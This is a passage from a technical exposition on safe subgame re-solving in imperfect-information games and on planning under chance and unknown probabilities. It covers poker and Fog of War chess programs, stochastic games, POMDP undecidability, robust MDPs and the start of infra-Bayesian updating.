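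Player 2 can use the selling price to work out how much it can let player 1 get by playing. If the coin lands Heads, player 1 can already get 0.5 by selling, so player 2 loses nothing by letting it get 0.5 by playing. Player 2 can then focus on reducing what player 1 gets by playing when the coin lands Tails.

### Re-solving on the blueprint's assumptions

Suppose the blueprint has player 1 play on with 3/4 of its Heads coins and half of its Tails coins. It has player 2 guess Heads half the time, guess Tails a quarter of the time and forfeit a quarter of the time. Against this player 2, playing on is worth $-\frac12+\frac14+\frac14=0$ with Heads and $\frac12-\frac14+\frac14=\frac12$ with Tails. Player 1 does best by selling Heads and playing on with Tails, which gets it 0.5 with either coin. The blueprint is therefore 0.5 worse for player 2 than optimal play.

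Brown and Sandholm call the most obvious method of re-solving unsafe. It assumes that both players have followed the blueprint so far, and it can make player 2's strategy more exploitable. Under that assumption, when player 1 plays on, the coin is Heads with probability $\frac{3/4}{3/4+1/2}=0.6$. Guessing Heads earns player 2 an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and guessing Tails loses 0.2, so the re-solved strategy always guesses Heads. Player 1 can respond by selling every Heads coin for 0.5 and playing on with every Tails coin to win 1, an average of 0.75. Re-solving has therefore raised player 2's exploitability from 0.5 to 0.75.

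A better blueprint doesn't fix the problem, which can occur even when the blueprint and the re-solving are both exact. Kubicek and colleagues show this with the Heads or Tails game from the previous section. If player 1 assumes that player 2 has followed its equilibrium strategy, both of player 1's options are equally good. Every strategy for player 1 then solves the rest of the game, including always choosing Heads, which guarantees only 0, less than player 1's security level.

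### Giving the opponent a way out

The first method with a proof came from Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*. The planner builds a slightly larger game around the subgame and solves that:

1. List every position in which the subgame could begin, given what both players have seen in public.
2. For each of the opponent's information sets among those positions, compute the most the opponent could earn from there against the blueprint. This is its opt-out value.
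3. Let chance draw one of the positions. The probabilities include chance's moves and the planner's own, but leave out the opponent's. The planner therefore assumes nothing about how the opponent has played.
4. Let the opponent either take its opt-out value, which ends the game, or enter the subgame.
5. Solve this game, keep the planner's strategy and throw away the opponent's.

The opponent can always opt out, so it gets at least its opt-out value. It can't get more in a solution, because the planner could play the blueprint, against which entering gives the opponent at most that value. So whichever cards the opponent holds, entering the subgame against a solution gives it no more than it would have got against the blueprint. Its best result in the whole game therefore can't have risen.

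Burch and colleagues' theorem puts this precisely. Let $\sigma$ be the planner's original strategy, and let $\sigma'$ be the same strategy with a new part for the subgame. Let $v(I\mid\sigma)$ be the opponent's best counterfactual value at its information set $I$ when the planner plays $\sigma$. In a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall,

$$v(I\mid\sigma')\le v(I\mid\sigma)\ \text{ for every } I \text{ at the start of the subgame}$$

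implies that $\sigma'$ is no more exploitable than $\sigma$. The theorem applies to a strategy however the planner found it. The opt-out game is just a way to find one that meets the condition.

In Coin Toss, player 1's opt-out values are 0 with Heads and 0.5 with Tails. If player 2 never forfeits, its probability $h$ of guessing Heads must satisfy $1-2h\le 0$ and $2h-1\le\frac12$, so $h$ can be anywhere from 50% to 75%. Player 1's best average payoff in the whole game is then between 0.25 and 0.5. The blueprint, which includes forfeits, is also a solution, so re-solving may return the strategy it was meant to improve. The optimal strategy of guessing Heads 25% of the time isn't a solution, because it would give player 1 more than its opt-out value with Heads.

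"Safe" therefore means no worse than the blueprint, which can be very bad. For example, if the blueprint for rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, an opponent who has chosen scissors loses every time, so its opt-out value is −1. Only always playing rock holds that opponent to −1, so safe re-solving has to return "always rock", a maximally exploitable strategy.

### When the proof applies

The theorem has conditions that working programs often miss.

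The planner has to solve the opt-out game exactly. If it re-solves for both players and stops early, Burch and colleagues bound the increase in exploitability by

$$(n-1)\,\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_R,$$

where $n$ is the number of both players' information sets at the start of the subgame, $\varepsilon_S$ is the exploitability of the original subgame strategy in the full game, and $\varepsilon_R$ is the exploitability of the new one in the opt-out game. With 100 information sets and both errors at 0.001, the bound is 0.1. Small errors can add up across all the hands that the players might hold.

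The opt-out values also have to be right. They are what a best-responding opponent would earn against the blueprint. Calculating them in a large game takes a lot of computation, so programs often estimate them.

Third, if a planner re-solves more than once in a game, the second re-solve must use the result of the first as its blueprint, both for the opt-out values and for the planner's own probabilities in step 3. Otherwise the planner protects itself relative to a strategy it no longer plays.

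### Maxmargin and reach re-solving

Plain re-solving only requires that no information set get worse, while maxmargin re-solving chooses the strategy whose smallest margin is largest. The margin at an information set is the opponent's opt-out value minus the value of entering against the new strategy. In Coin Toss the margins are $2h-1$ for Heads and $\frac32-2h$ for Tails. The smaller margin is largest at $h=5/8$, where both are 1/4. Playing on with Tails is then worth 0.25 to player 1, and selling Heads still earns 0.5, so player 1's best average is 0.375.

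That is better than the blueprint's 0.5, but player 2 is still defending against player 1 playing on with Heads. Player 1 has no reason to do that, because it is worth 0 against the blueprint and selling is worth 0.5. Playing on with Heads gives up half a point, which Brown and Sandholm call a gift. Their reach re-solving adds the gift to the opt-out value. The Heads margin becomes $2h-\frac12$, so the two margins are equal at $h=1/2$ and player 1's best average drops to 0.25.

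| Player 2's strategy | Guesses Heads | Playing on with Heads is worth | Playing on with Tails is worth | Player 1's best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 25% | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Blueprint (25% forfeits) | 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe re-solving | 100% | −1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Safe re-solving, no forfeits | 50% to 75% | 0 to −0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Maxmargin | 62.5% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
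| Reach re-solving with maxmargin | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The gift calculation assumes that selling ends the game. If more play followed a sale, player 2 would re-solve that part too when play reached it, and selling might be worth less than it is under the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm's theorem therefore counts only the part of a gift that is certain to remain.

The planner also must not use the same gift in more than one subgame. Suppose that after player 1 plays on, a public coin flip leads to one of two identical guessing games, and the blueprint guesses each side half the time in both. With Heads, playing on is worth 0 to player 1 and selling is worth 0.5. If player 2 re-solves only one of the guessing games, it can always guess Tails there, because this raises the average value of playing on with Heads only to 0.5, the same as selling. But if player 2 reasons the same way in both games,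 playing on with Heads is worth 1, which is more than selling. Player 2 sees only one branch in an actual game, but the proof has to cover what it would have done in every branch, because player 1 chooses whether to play on before the coin flip.

### Choosing among safe solutions

Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, found that the range in the "safe re-solving" row is typical, not peculiar to a toy game. An opt-out game usually has infinitely many equilibria. They all have the same value in that game, but some leave the planner much more exploitable in the full game than others. Often the opponent opts out everywhere in equilibrium, so the solver can return any subgame strategy that keeps the opponent from entering, even one that otherwise plays the subgame badly.

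They add such a reason by assuming a tiny probability that the opponent enters by mistake. The solver then picks a safe strategy that also does well against those mistakes. The probabilities of these mistakes can follow the blueprint, so that the opponent enters more often with hands that would have reached that part of the game under the blueprint. This uses the same information as unsafe re-solving, but only to choose among strategies that are already safe.

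In tests on Leduc hold'em, Liar's dice and the bidding game Goofspiel, with 45 blueprints per game, the change cut exploitability by more than half in the best cases. It did about as well as unsafe re-solving where the blueprint was poor, and it kept its guarantee where the blueprint was good and unsafe re-solving made play worse. Kubíček and colleagues also show that maxmargin is sometimes worse than plain re-solving, contrary to common belief. There was already a sign of this in Coin Toss, where guessing Heads half the time is a solution of plain re-solving and beats maxmargin's 0.375.

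The refinement can also lead to a bad choice. In Coin Toss, player 1 plays on more often with Heads than with Tails in the blueprint, so the assumed mistakes favour guessing Heads as often as safety allows, which is 75% of the time. This leaves player 1 with 0.5, the worst result in the safe range.

### Libratus, DeepStack and no-limit poker

Brown and Sandholm measured these methods on a reduced form of no-limit hold'em, small enough to compute exploitability directly. To get blueprints of different quality, they merged the 1,286,792 information sets that follow each betting sequence into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups. The results are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, and lower is better:

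| Method | 200 groups | 2,000 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe re-solving | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| Safe re-solving | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
| Maxmargin | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 |
| Reach re-solving with maxmargin | 134.0 | 72.2 | 18.8 |
| Re-solving with estimated opt-out values | 52.6 | 41.9 | 30.1 |
| Reach re-solving with estimates and an allowance for their errors | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 |

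With the two coarser blueprints, unsafe re-solving did much better than the safe methods, but with the finest one it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable. A programmer could not have told from the method itself which result to expect.

The estimates in the last two rows replace the blueprint's actual opt-out values with guesses at what the opponent would earn if both sides played well. This loses the guarantee of doing no worse than the blueprint. For games in which all actions are public, Brown and Sandholm prove that maxmargin with estimates produces a strategy at most $2\Delta$ more exploitable than the best one the planner could reach by changing only the subgames, where $\Delta$ is the largest error in the estimates. Using estimates works because values are easier to get right than strategies. In one test, a model 0.02% of the size of the full game produced a strategy for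 the first player that a best response could beat by 112 thousandths of a big blind per hand, but its estimate of the second player's expected winnings was 35, close to the correct figure of about 37.

Re-solving also helps with unexpected bets. A blueprint includes only a few bet sizes, and earlier programs treated any other bet as the nearest one in the blueprint, so a bet of 101 counted as 100. Brown and Sandholm instead add the actual bet to the game and re-solve from there, repeating this for each new unexpected bet. Strict safety would require a reliable opt-out value for the added bet, which the blueprint doesn't provide, so here too they use estimates.

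These techniques were a key part of Libratus, the first program to beat top humans at heads-up no-limit hold'em. DeepStack, from the same period, used a similar form of repeated re-solving. According to Kubíček and colleagues, its developers chose the plain opt-out construction over maxmargin because it had done better in early experiments. Both programs showed their strength by beating people, but nobody knows how much a perfect opponent could win against either of them, because the full game is far too large for the kind of direct calculation that settled this question for limit hold'em.

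### Sampling the hidden state

A much simpler way to plan with hidden information is to guess the hidden facts, solve the resulting game as if everything were visible, repeat this for many guesses and pick the move with the best average result. Bridge programs have long worked this way, and the approach lets programmers reuse methods developed for chess programs.

The problem arises even without an opponent. Suppose a coin lies under a cup. The player can take 0.5 points and stop, guess which side is up, or give up 0.1 points to look under the cup and then guess. A correct guess wins 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. The three options are worth 0.5, 0 and 0.9 points on average, so the player should look.

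A planner that samples the coin gets a different answer. If it samples Heads, guessing Heads wins 1 point, and if it samples Tails, guessing Tails wins 1 point. In every sample, then, guessing is worth 1, looking 0.9 and stopping 0.5. The planner therefore guesses without looking and averages 0. More samples don't help, because every sample yields the same three values.

Ian Frank and David Basin, who studied bridge programs in the 1990s, named this error strategy fusion. The planner has combined "guess Heads if it is Heads" and "guess Tails if it is Tails" into a plan that nobody could carry out, because the two positions are in the same information set. A planner that makes this error assigns no value to gathering information, since it acts as though it will have the information anyway. If the opponent also sees everything in the planner's samples, the planner assigns no value to bluffing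 or concealment either.

Sampling hidden states isn't itself the mistake, because a planner can do it and still require the same behaviour in positions that a player can't tell apart. The opt-out construction does this by keeping the information sets of the original game.

### When the subgame is too large

To keep the information sets, the safe construction must include more positions than the planner considers possible. The opponent may be unable to tell a position that the planner considers possible from one that the planner has ruled out. In that second position, the planner would have considered still others possible. The common-knowledge set contains every position reached through such links. In heads-up hold'em, it has at most about 1.6 million positions, one for each way to deal two cards to each player.

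The problem is far worse in Fog of War chess, where players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and the game ends when someone captures a king. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2025) calculate that a single information set often has a million positions and can have a billion, while common-knowledge sets can reach $10^{18}$. In one of their examples, nine levels of "I think that you think" link two positions that have nothing obvious in common, each reached after both sides have made two moves.

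Zhang and Sandholm (2021), in *Subgame solving without common knowledge*, had proposed leaving most of this out. In their simplest version, the planner keeps only the positions it considers possible itself and treats its own strategy everywhere else as fixed. They also proved that this version can perform very badly.

In the counterexample, chance picks a number from 1 to 100, which only the planner sees and which doesn't affect the payoffs. The two players each choose Heads or Tails, and the opponent wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't. Under its blueprint, the planner chooses Heads 52% of the time whatever the number is, so an opponent who always chooses Heads wins 0.04 points per play on average.

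Now suppose the number is 37, and the planner re-solves for that number alone. It treats its 52% chance of Heads as fixed for the other 99 numbers, so it chooses Tails at 37 to correct the slight overall lean towards Heads. This would be an improvement if it happened only at 37. But the planner reasons the same way at every number, so it always chooses Tails, and an opponent who knows this wins every play. Exploitability rises from 0.04 to 1, a factor of 25, and this factor grows in proportion to the number of possible numbers.

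Their paper offers some ways to get a guarantee back:

- The planner can write each new solution permanently into the blueprint and use it only from the next game on. Exploitability then never rises, though the planner has to store every solution it has found.
- It can decide in advance how often it may depart from the blueprint at each information set. In the game with 100 numbers, re-solving one time in a hundred is safe.
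- It can settle for a weaker promise. If it re-solves at every information set it reaches, no equilibrium strategy of the opponent can exploit the result. An opponent who does exploit it must leave equilibrium play and become exploitable in turn.

In medium-sized test games, the unprotected method always reduced exploitability, so the counterexample may be unusual. A chess program based on the method beat an amateur but lost to the world's top-rated player.

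### Obscuro

Obscuro, the Fog of War program from the 2025 paper, keeps a list of all positions consistent with its observations, usually up to a million, and samples at most a few hundred of them. It builds a game tree from the sample and its earlier calculations, leaving out positions that "everyone knows that everyone knows" are impossible. It then alternates between solving this tree with a fast variant of CFR+ and extending it at positions the current strategies are likely to reach. It can also revise its own strategy at nearby information sets where the 2021 method would have frozen it.

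The proofs don't cover everything that Obscuro does. Zhang and Sandholm say that leaving out positions is not always sound, because some of them could matter to the decision. The solver's convergence proof applies to the average strategy, but Obscuro plays the latest one. It also chooses randomly among at most three moves, and only when it classifies its strategy as safe. At the edge of the search tree, it uses Stockfish 14, an ordinary chess engine that evaluates the position as if both players could see the whole board, so Obscuro gives no value to keeping a piece hidden beyond that point.

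In a match of 1,000 games against the 2021 program, Obscuro won 834, drew 33 and lost 133, a score of 85.1%. It also played people of varying skill, including the top-ranked one, and Zhang and Sandholm conclude that it is stronger than any other known player. The results are good evidence that it plays well, but much weaker evidence about its worst case. The Go program KataGo was also stronger than every human when Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that beat it in most games.

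### Ataraxos

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than $10^{33}$ possible configurations. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that plays Stratego without building a subgame. It first plays against itself to learn a policy, a neural network that gives a probability for each move. A second network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces.

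To choose a move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements of those pieces and plays each candidate move forward for up to 40 moves, with the policy choosing for both sides. Each side in these simulated games acts only on what it could see, so the planner avoids the strategy fusion described above. Ataraxos then shifts its probabilities towards the moves that did better, in a single limited step, and samples its move from the updated probabilities.

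Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him and had three weeks to look for weaknesses, so the match was a somewhat harder test than a single game against a stranger. If the games had been independent, an evenly matched program would have won at least 15 of the 16 decisive games less than 0.03% of the time. But 20 games against one person is a much shorter search for weaknesses than the millions of games that an adversary trained to find them could play.

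The experiments on the search step are more informative about safety. Search raised the trained policy's Elo rating from 2095 to 2218, where a 100-point lead means scoring about 64%. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty for moving away from the trained policy, the rating with search fell to 1733, far below the policy alone. The search assumes that the opponent plays like Ataraxos itself, and without the penalty it chose moves that worked only against such an opponent. The search is a form of unsafe re-solving, as in Coin Toss, but in a larger game and with a penalty that limits the damage.

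### A bound on how far re-solving can drift

In August 2026 Kubicek and colleagues, in the same paper as the Heads or Tails example, asked what can be proved about such a penalty when the planner takes many steps instead of one. They work with policy-gradient methods, which repeatedly nudge a network's probabilities towards actions that earned more. The penalty has strength $\eta$ and pulls towards a fixed reference strategy. If the reference pair of strategies has total exploitability $\varepsilon$, and the planner solves the whole game with the penalty, the new pair's total exploitability is at most

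$$\varepsilon+R\sqrt{\frac{4\varepsilon}{\eta}},$$

where $R$ is the largest reward in the game.

With $R=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\eta=0.1$, the square root is $\sqrt{0.4}\approx 0.63$, and the bound is about 0.64. The theorem therefore allows a nearly perfect pair of strategies to become 64 times as exploitable. Limiting the possible increase to 0.01 would require $\eta=400$, a penalty so heavy that the strategy would hardly change. The experiments used $\eta=0.2$.

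The theorem also assumes that the planner re-solves the whole game. If the planner re-solves only one subgame on the blueprint's assumptions, the bound holds within that subgame, but exploitability in the full game can exceed it. The proof treats a strategy as probabilities over complete plans or sequences of moves, whereas the networks choose probabilities separately at each decision.

The paper also includes a version of the opt-out construction. A small temporary network determines whether the opponent enters, and another network supplies the possible positions, so the program never has to list them. The older safety theorem applies if training reaches an exact equilibrium with correct opt-out values. In small games, both the opt-out version and the penalty improved weak blueprints. But with the strongest blueprints for Goofspiel and Leduc hold'em, the opt-out version slightly increased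 exploitability. Kubicek and colleagues suspect that training stopped too early and that the estimated values were noisy, which would violate two of the proof's conditions.

In games too large for exploitability to be measured, the methods could only be tested in matches. Agents that used re-solving won more than 80% of their Battleship games against opponents that used a blueprint without re-solving. The theoretically unsafe version often scored higher than the opt-out version, which may well happen when the opponent isn't looking for weaknesses to exploit.

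## Chance events and unknown probabilities

Both players in backgammon can see the whole position, but a perfect player can still lose because of bad rolls. Backward induction accounts for the dice by valuing a position before a roll as the average of the values that could follow, weighted by their probabilities. As with hidden information, the player can guarantee only an average result, and that guarantee depends on having the right probabilities for the dice.

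### Three promises about a risky plan

Suppose plan A pays 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 otherwise, while plan B always pays 3. Plan A averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Which plan is better depends on what the planner wants to promise:

| Promise | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 4 | 3 | A |
| Payoff reached with probability at least 90% | 10 | 3 | A |
| Payoff reached with probability at least 95% | −50 | 3 | B |
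| Payoff reached in every run | −50 | 3 | B |

Backward induction can compute all of these guarantees if the planner changes the game slightly. For a high-probability bound, the planner replaces each payoff with 1 if it meets a target and 0 otherwise. The value of the new game is the highest probability of meeting the target that the planner can guarantee. For a bound that holds in every run, the planner treats chance as an opponent that always picks the worst outcome for the planner.

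With repetition, the likely result moves closer to the average. A has about a 70% chance of earning more than B over 100 independent runs, and about a 96% chance over 1,000. These figures assume that the planner can continue after losses. If one failure ends the series, the chance of completing 100 runs of A is less than 1 in 30,000.

Now suppose the planner knows only that A fails with a probability $p$ between 0.05 and 0.15. A's average is $10-60p$, which ranges from 7 down to 1. A planner that wants the best worst-case average chooses B, because B's average is 3 and A's could be as low as 1. A is better on average only if $p$ is below 7/60, or about 11.7%.

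Settling this by testing can take many runs. If A fails one time in ten, the probability that 20 runs all succeed is $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12. At a failure rate of 15%, it is still about 0.04. After 20 straight successes, the planner can claim with 95% confidence only that A's failure rate $p$ is below 13.9%, which allows an average as low as 1.65. By the same calculation, the lowest average rises above 3 only after 25 straight successes. The bound that holds for every individual run stays at −50 regardless of the number of successes.

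### Stochastic games and the Big Match

Many games with chance have no fixed end. In a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, play moves among a finite number of states. In each round both players see the state and choose actions at the same time. Their choices determine the payoff and the probabilities for the next state.

Shapley's solution discounts the future. The current round gets weight $\lambda$ and everything after it gets weight $1-\lambda$. The values of the states then satisfy

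$$v(s)=\operatorname{val}_{i,j}\Big[\lambda\, g(s,i,j)+(1-\lambda)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,i,j)\,v(s')\Big],$$

where $g$ is the payoff, $P$ gives the probabilities for the next state, and $\operatorname{val}$ is the minimax value of the table with a row for each action $i$ of player 1 and a column for each action $j$ of player 2. A planner can start with any guess for $v$ and apply the equation repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $1-\lambda$, so the guesses converge. Both players also have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state.

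Matters are harder when the players care about their long-run average. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, for instance, covers a game called the Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957:

| | Player 2 chooses Left | Player 2 chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops | 1 in this and every later round | 0 in this and every later round |
| Player 1 continues | 0 in this round | 1 in this round |

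With discounting, the value is 1/2 for every $\lambda$, and player 1 secures it by stopping with probability $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ in each round, which is about 1% when $\lambda$ is 0.01. As $\lambda$ shrinks, player 1 becomes more patient and this probability approaches zero. In the limit player 1 never stops, and that strategy guarantees nothing because it earns zero against an opponent who always chooses Left.

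Letting the stopping probability depend on the round number doesn't help player 1. Player 2 can work out a round after which player 1 is very unlikely to stop for the first time, then choose Right until that round and Left afterwards. If player 1 stops by then, it gets 0 forever. Otherwise, it will probably never stop and will get 0 in every later round.

Player 1 has to respond to what player 2 has done. David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found a suitable strategy in 1968, which *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2019) sets out. Let $m$ be the number of times player 2 has chosen Right minus the number of times it has chosen Left. Player 1 fixes a whole number $M$ and stops with probability

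$$\frac{1}{(m+M+1)^2}.$$

With $M=49$, player 1 stops in the first round with probability 1/2,500. If player 2 keeps choosing Left, this probability rises until player 1 is certain to stop by round 50, after which it gets 1 forever. If player 2 keeps choosing Right, the probability falls so quickly that player 1 has a 98% chance of never stopping and so collecting 1 in every round. Against any opponent, the strategy secures a long-run average of at least $M/(2M+2)$, or 0.49 here. A larger $M$ brings this guarantee closer to 1/2, but player 1 needs a longer game to achieve it.

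Player 2 can hold player 1 to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin each round, so 1/2 is the value. Yet no strategy of player 1 secures exactly 1/2. A strategy that never stops gets 0 against constant Left. Any other strategy has some history after which it stops with positive probability. Player 2 can toss its coin until that history occurs, choose Right once, and then return to the coin. If player 1 stops when player 2 chooses Right, it gets 0 forever. If it continues, it gets a single payoff of 1, which doesn't affect the long-run average. Player 1 averages 1/2 in all other cases, so its overall expected average is slightly below 1/2.

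In 1981 Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved that every finite stochastic game has a long-run value that both players can get arbitrarily close to. Playing near-optimally may require remembering a lot about earlier play. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) cites a result that, in the Big Match, the number of memory states needed by round $n$ grows no faster than a power of $\log n$. The paper also reduces the memory requirements for stochastic games in general.

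### When the value never settles

Mertens and Neyman's theorem requires the players to see the state. Mertens conjectured that even when the state is hidden, the value of a zero-sum game approaches a limit as the game gets longer or its players become more patient.

*Zero-Sum Repeated Games* (Ziliotto, 2016) disproved this with a game of seven states. Each player has two actions, and there are two possible signals about the state. The players take turns, see each other's actions and their payoffs, and always have the same information. Even so, the discounted value does not converge as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

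The current payoff always hurts the player in control, so that player wants to escape it. It can wait for signals that make quitting safer, or quit now and risk making the bad payoff permanent. Ziliotto shows that the discounted game reduces to each player choosing how long to wait. Player 1 can choose any whole number, while player 2 can choose only even numbers. The best waiting time grows as the players become more patient. The restriction hurts player 2 more when that time is near an odd number than when it is near an even one, so the game's value keeps rising and falling as patience increases.

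A second example extends the failure to ordinary averages over $n$ rounds. Every fixed length still has an exact value, which a planner that knows the length can secure, but there is no single value to aim for if the planner knows only that the game will be "very long". The example also refutes Mertens's further conjecture that a player who observes everything the opponent observes can secure the limiting value in long games, because no limiting value exists.

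### Questions that no algorithm can answer

Hidden states make planning harder even without an opponent. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a planning problem in which the world's state changes by chance and the planner has only partial information about the current state. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that whether a POMDP has a plan whose probability of success exceeds a given threshold is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that this is true even if the planner receives no observations.

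The difficulty comes from having no limit on plan length. An algorithm can test longer and longer plans and will eventually find a good enough one if it exists. But if there isn't one, no algorithm can detect this in every case. With a limit of 100 steps, there are only finitely many plans to check.

Discounting makes approximate answers computable. Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1, and each step counts 99% as much as the one before. Everything after step 917 is then worth less than 0.01 in total, so a planner can ignore it and still come within 0.01 of the best result. The search is finite, though it may be far too large to carry out. It remains undecidable whether the best result exceeds an exact threshold, because the two might be equal, and no approximation can rule that out.

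*Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* (Chatterjee and Doyen, 2011) studies a player who tries to reach a target while an opponent tries to prevent it. If the player sees only part of the state, no algorithm can decide in general whether the player can reach the target with probability at least 1/2, even when there is no opponent. An algorithm can decide whether the player can reach it with probability 1. The answer to that question depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities.

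If the opponent sees everything and the player sees only part of the state, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst cases take time exponential in the size of the game. Chatterjee and Doyen found, contrary to earlier claims, that the player may need to remember more than the set of states the game could currently be in if it can't randomise, or if it randomises but doesn't see which action came up. Even a player that sees everything may need memory that grows as a tower of exponentials to win, if it can't randomise and the opponent sees only part of the state.

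It is also undecidable whether a planner can ensure, with probability 1, that it makes only finitely many mistakes. According to *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013), proofs of this kind depend on strategies with infinite memory, which no real machine has. But questions about exact probabilities remain undecidable even when the planner is limited to finite memory.

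| Question about a planner that sees only part of the state | Can an algorithm always answer it? |
|---|---|
| Can it succeed within 100 steps with probability above 1/2? | Yes |
| Can it ever succeed with probability above 1/2? | No |
| Can it reach a target with probability 1? | Yes |
| Can it make only finitely many mistakes, with probability 1? | No |
| What is the best discounted reward, to within 0.01? | Yes |
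| Does the best discounted reward exceed an exact threshold? | No |

### Treating unknown odds as an adversary

All of these problems assume that the planner knows the probabilities, but in practice it usually has to estimate them from data. A plan that is optimal for the estimates can do badly if they are slightly wrong.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains the worst-case approach. A Markov decision process is like a POMDP except that the planner sees the state. The robust version replaces the single table of transition probabilities with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, which contains every table the planner treats as possible. The planner then solves

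$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} R(\pi,P),$$

where $R(\pi,P)$ is the average discounted reward of policy $\pi$ when the true probabilities are $P$. It is as if the planner chose a policy and an adversary then chose the probabilities. This gives a security guarantee against nature, provided that the true probabilities are in the set.

Data can support that condition. If a statistical procedure produces sets that contain the true probabilities at least 95% of the time, the worst-case average that the planner computes from such a set is a valid lower bound on the true average at least 95% of the time. The calculation with 25 successful runs of plan A was a small example. The bound applies only to the average, so an individual run can still lose 50.

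The planner can use backward induction if the set is rectangular, which means that the adversary can choose the probabilities independently for each state. This property is called *s-rectangularity*, and a stronger version also lets the adversary choose independently for each action. If the set is also closed and contains every mixture of its members (convexity), some optimal policy depends only on the current state. The equations look like Shapley's, with nature as player 2. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that, in general, this kind of calculation works only for rectangular sets.

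Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément's proof uses a traveller on a network of towns. The planner has no decisions to make and earns a reward whenever the traveller is home. The adversary sets the traveller's transition probabilities, but the probabilities of entering each town must add up to 1. It minimises the reward by keeping the traveller away for as long as possible, using a tour that visits every other town exactly once before returning home, if the network has one. Computing the worst case would therefore reveal whether such a tour exists, which is NP-hard to decide.

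Whether the set of possible probabilities is convex also matters, because it affects whether the planner gains from learning. Suppose the planner repeatedly chooses between two levers, one that always leads to a reward of 1 and one that never leads to a reward, without knowing which is which. If its policy can't depend on past results, the best it can do is choose at random, which works half the time. A policy that remembers the first result can choose correctly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward available every second step, the expected total is about 2.4 without memory and 4.3 with it. But if the set also contains the mixture in which each lever works half the time, no policy can guarantee more than about 2.4, because the levers may be equally good and past results would then not help the planner choose.

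A planner can always make its set rectangular by adding possibilities, but this can make the planner far too pessimistic. Suppose one job succeeds with an unknown probability $p$ and a second with probability $1-p$, and each success gives a reward of 1. The expected total reward is 1 whatever $p$ is. A rectangular set lets the adversary use $p=0$ for the first job and $p=1$ for the second, so the expected reward the planner can guarantee falls to 0.

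### A planner that abandons its own plan

Keeping the smaller set has a different drawback. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) gives an example in which a coin lands Heads with probability 2/3. Before guessing how the coin landed, the planner sees a red or green light but does not know how the light is related to the coin. A correct guess earns 1 point.

Before seeing the light, the planner's best worst-case plan is to guess Heads whatever the colour, which averages 2/3. Suppose the light then turns red. Red might appear only with Tails, or only with Heads, so if the planner updates every distribution in its set on the red light, the probability of Heads could be anything from 0 to 1. The best worst-case response is then to guess at random, which averages 1/2. The same happens if the light is green.

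So the planner can predict that it will abandon its plan whatever it sees. Judged by its original set, not seeing the light would be worth up to 1/6 of a point. A planner with a single probability distribution would never give up points to avoid free information in a problem like this.

The planner guards against a different worst case after each color. After red, the worst case is that red rules out Heads, and after green, it is that green rules out Heads. Each case is consistent with the planner's set, but they can't both be true because the coin lands Heads two times in three.

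Grünwald and Halpern explain the reversal as a switch between two games. If an adversary chooses the distribution before the light comes on, always guessing Heads is optimal throughout the game. If it chooses afterwards, guessing at random is optimal throughout. The planner reverses its decision because it plans for the first game and then acts as if it were in the second.

They also prove that the conflict disappears if the set is rectangular, meaning that it contains every combination of its possible probabilities for the light with its possible probabilities for the coin given each colour. Any rule that is worst-case optimal after each observation is then also worst-case optimal beforehand. In this example, making the set rectangular enlarges it to include every possible distribution. The planner becomes consistent but loses the information that Heads has probability 2/3, so it can guarantee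 only 1/2.

### Infra-Bayesian updating

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, keeps the smaller set and changes the update. They wanted a theory for agents whose hypotheses can't describe the world completely. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning require the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses. An agent that is part of the world, alongside other systems as complex as it is, can't expect to meet this condition. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave parts of the environment unspecified, without assigning probabilities to the possibilities, and the agent plans for the worst case consistent with the hypothesis.

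Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe the update for finite problems. The agent stores a set of pairs $(m,b)$. The first part, $m$, is a probability distribution that may have been scaled up or down, and $b$ is a fixed number of points called the offset. A plan with payoff $f$ has the worst-case value

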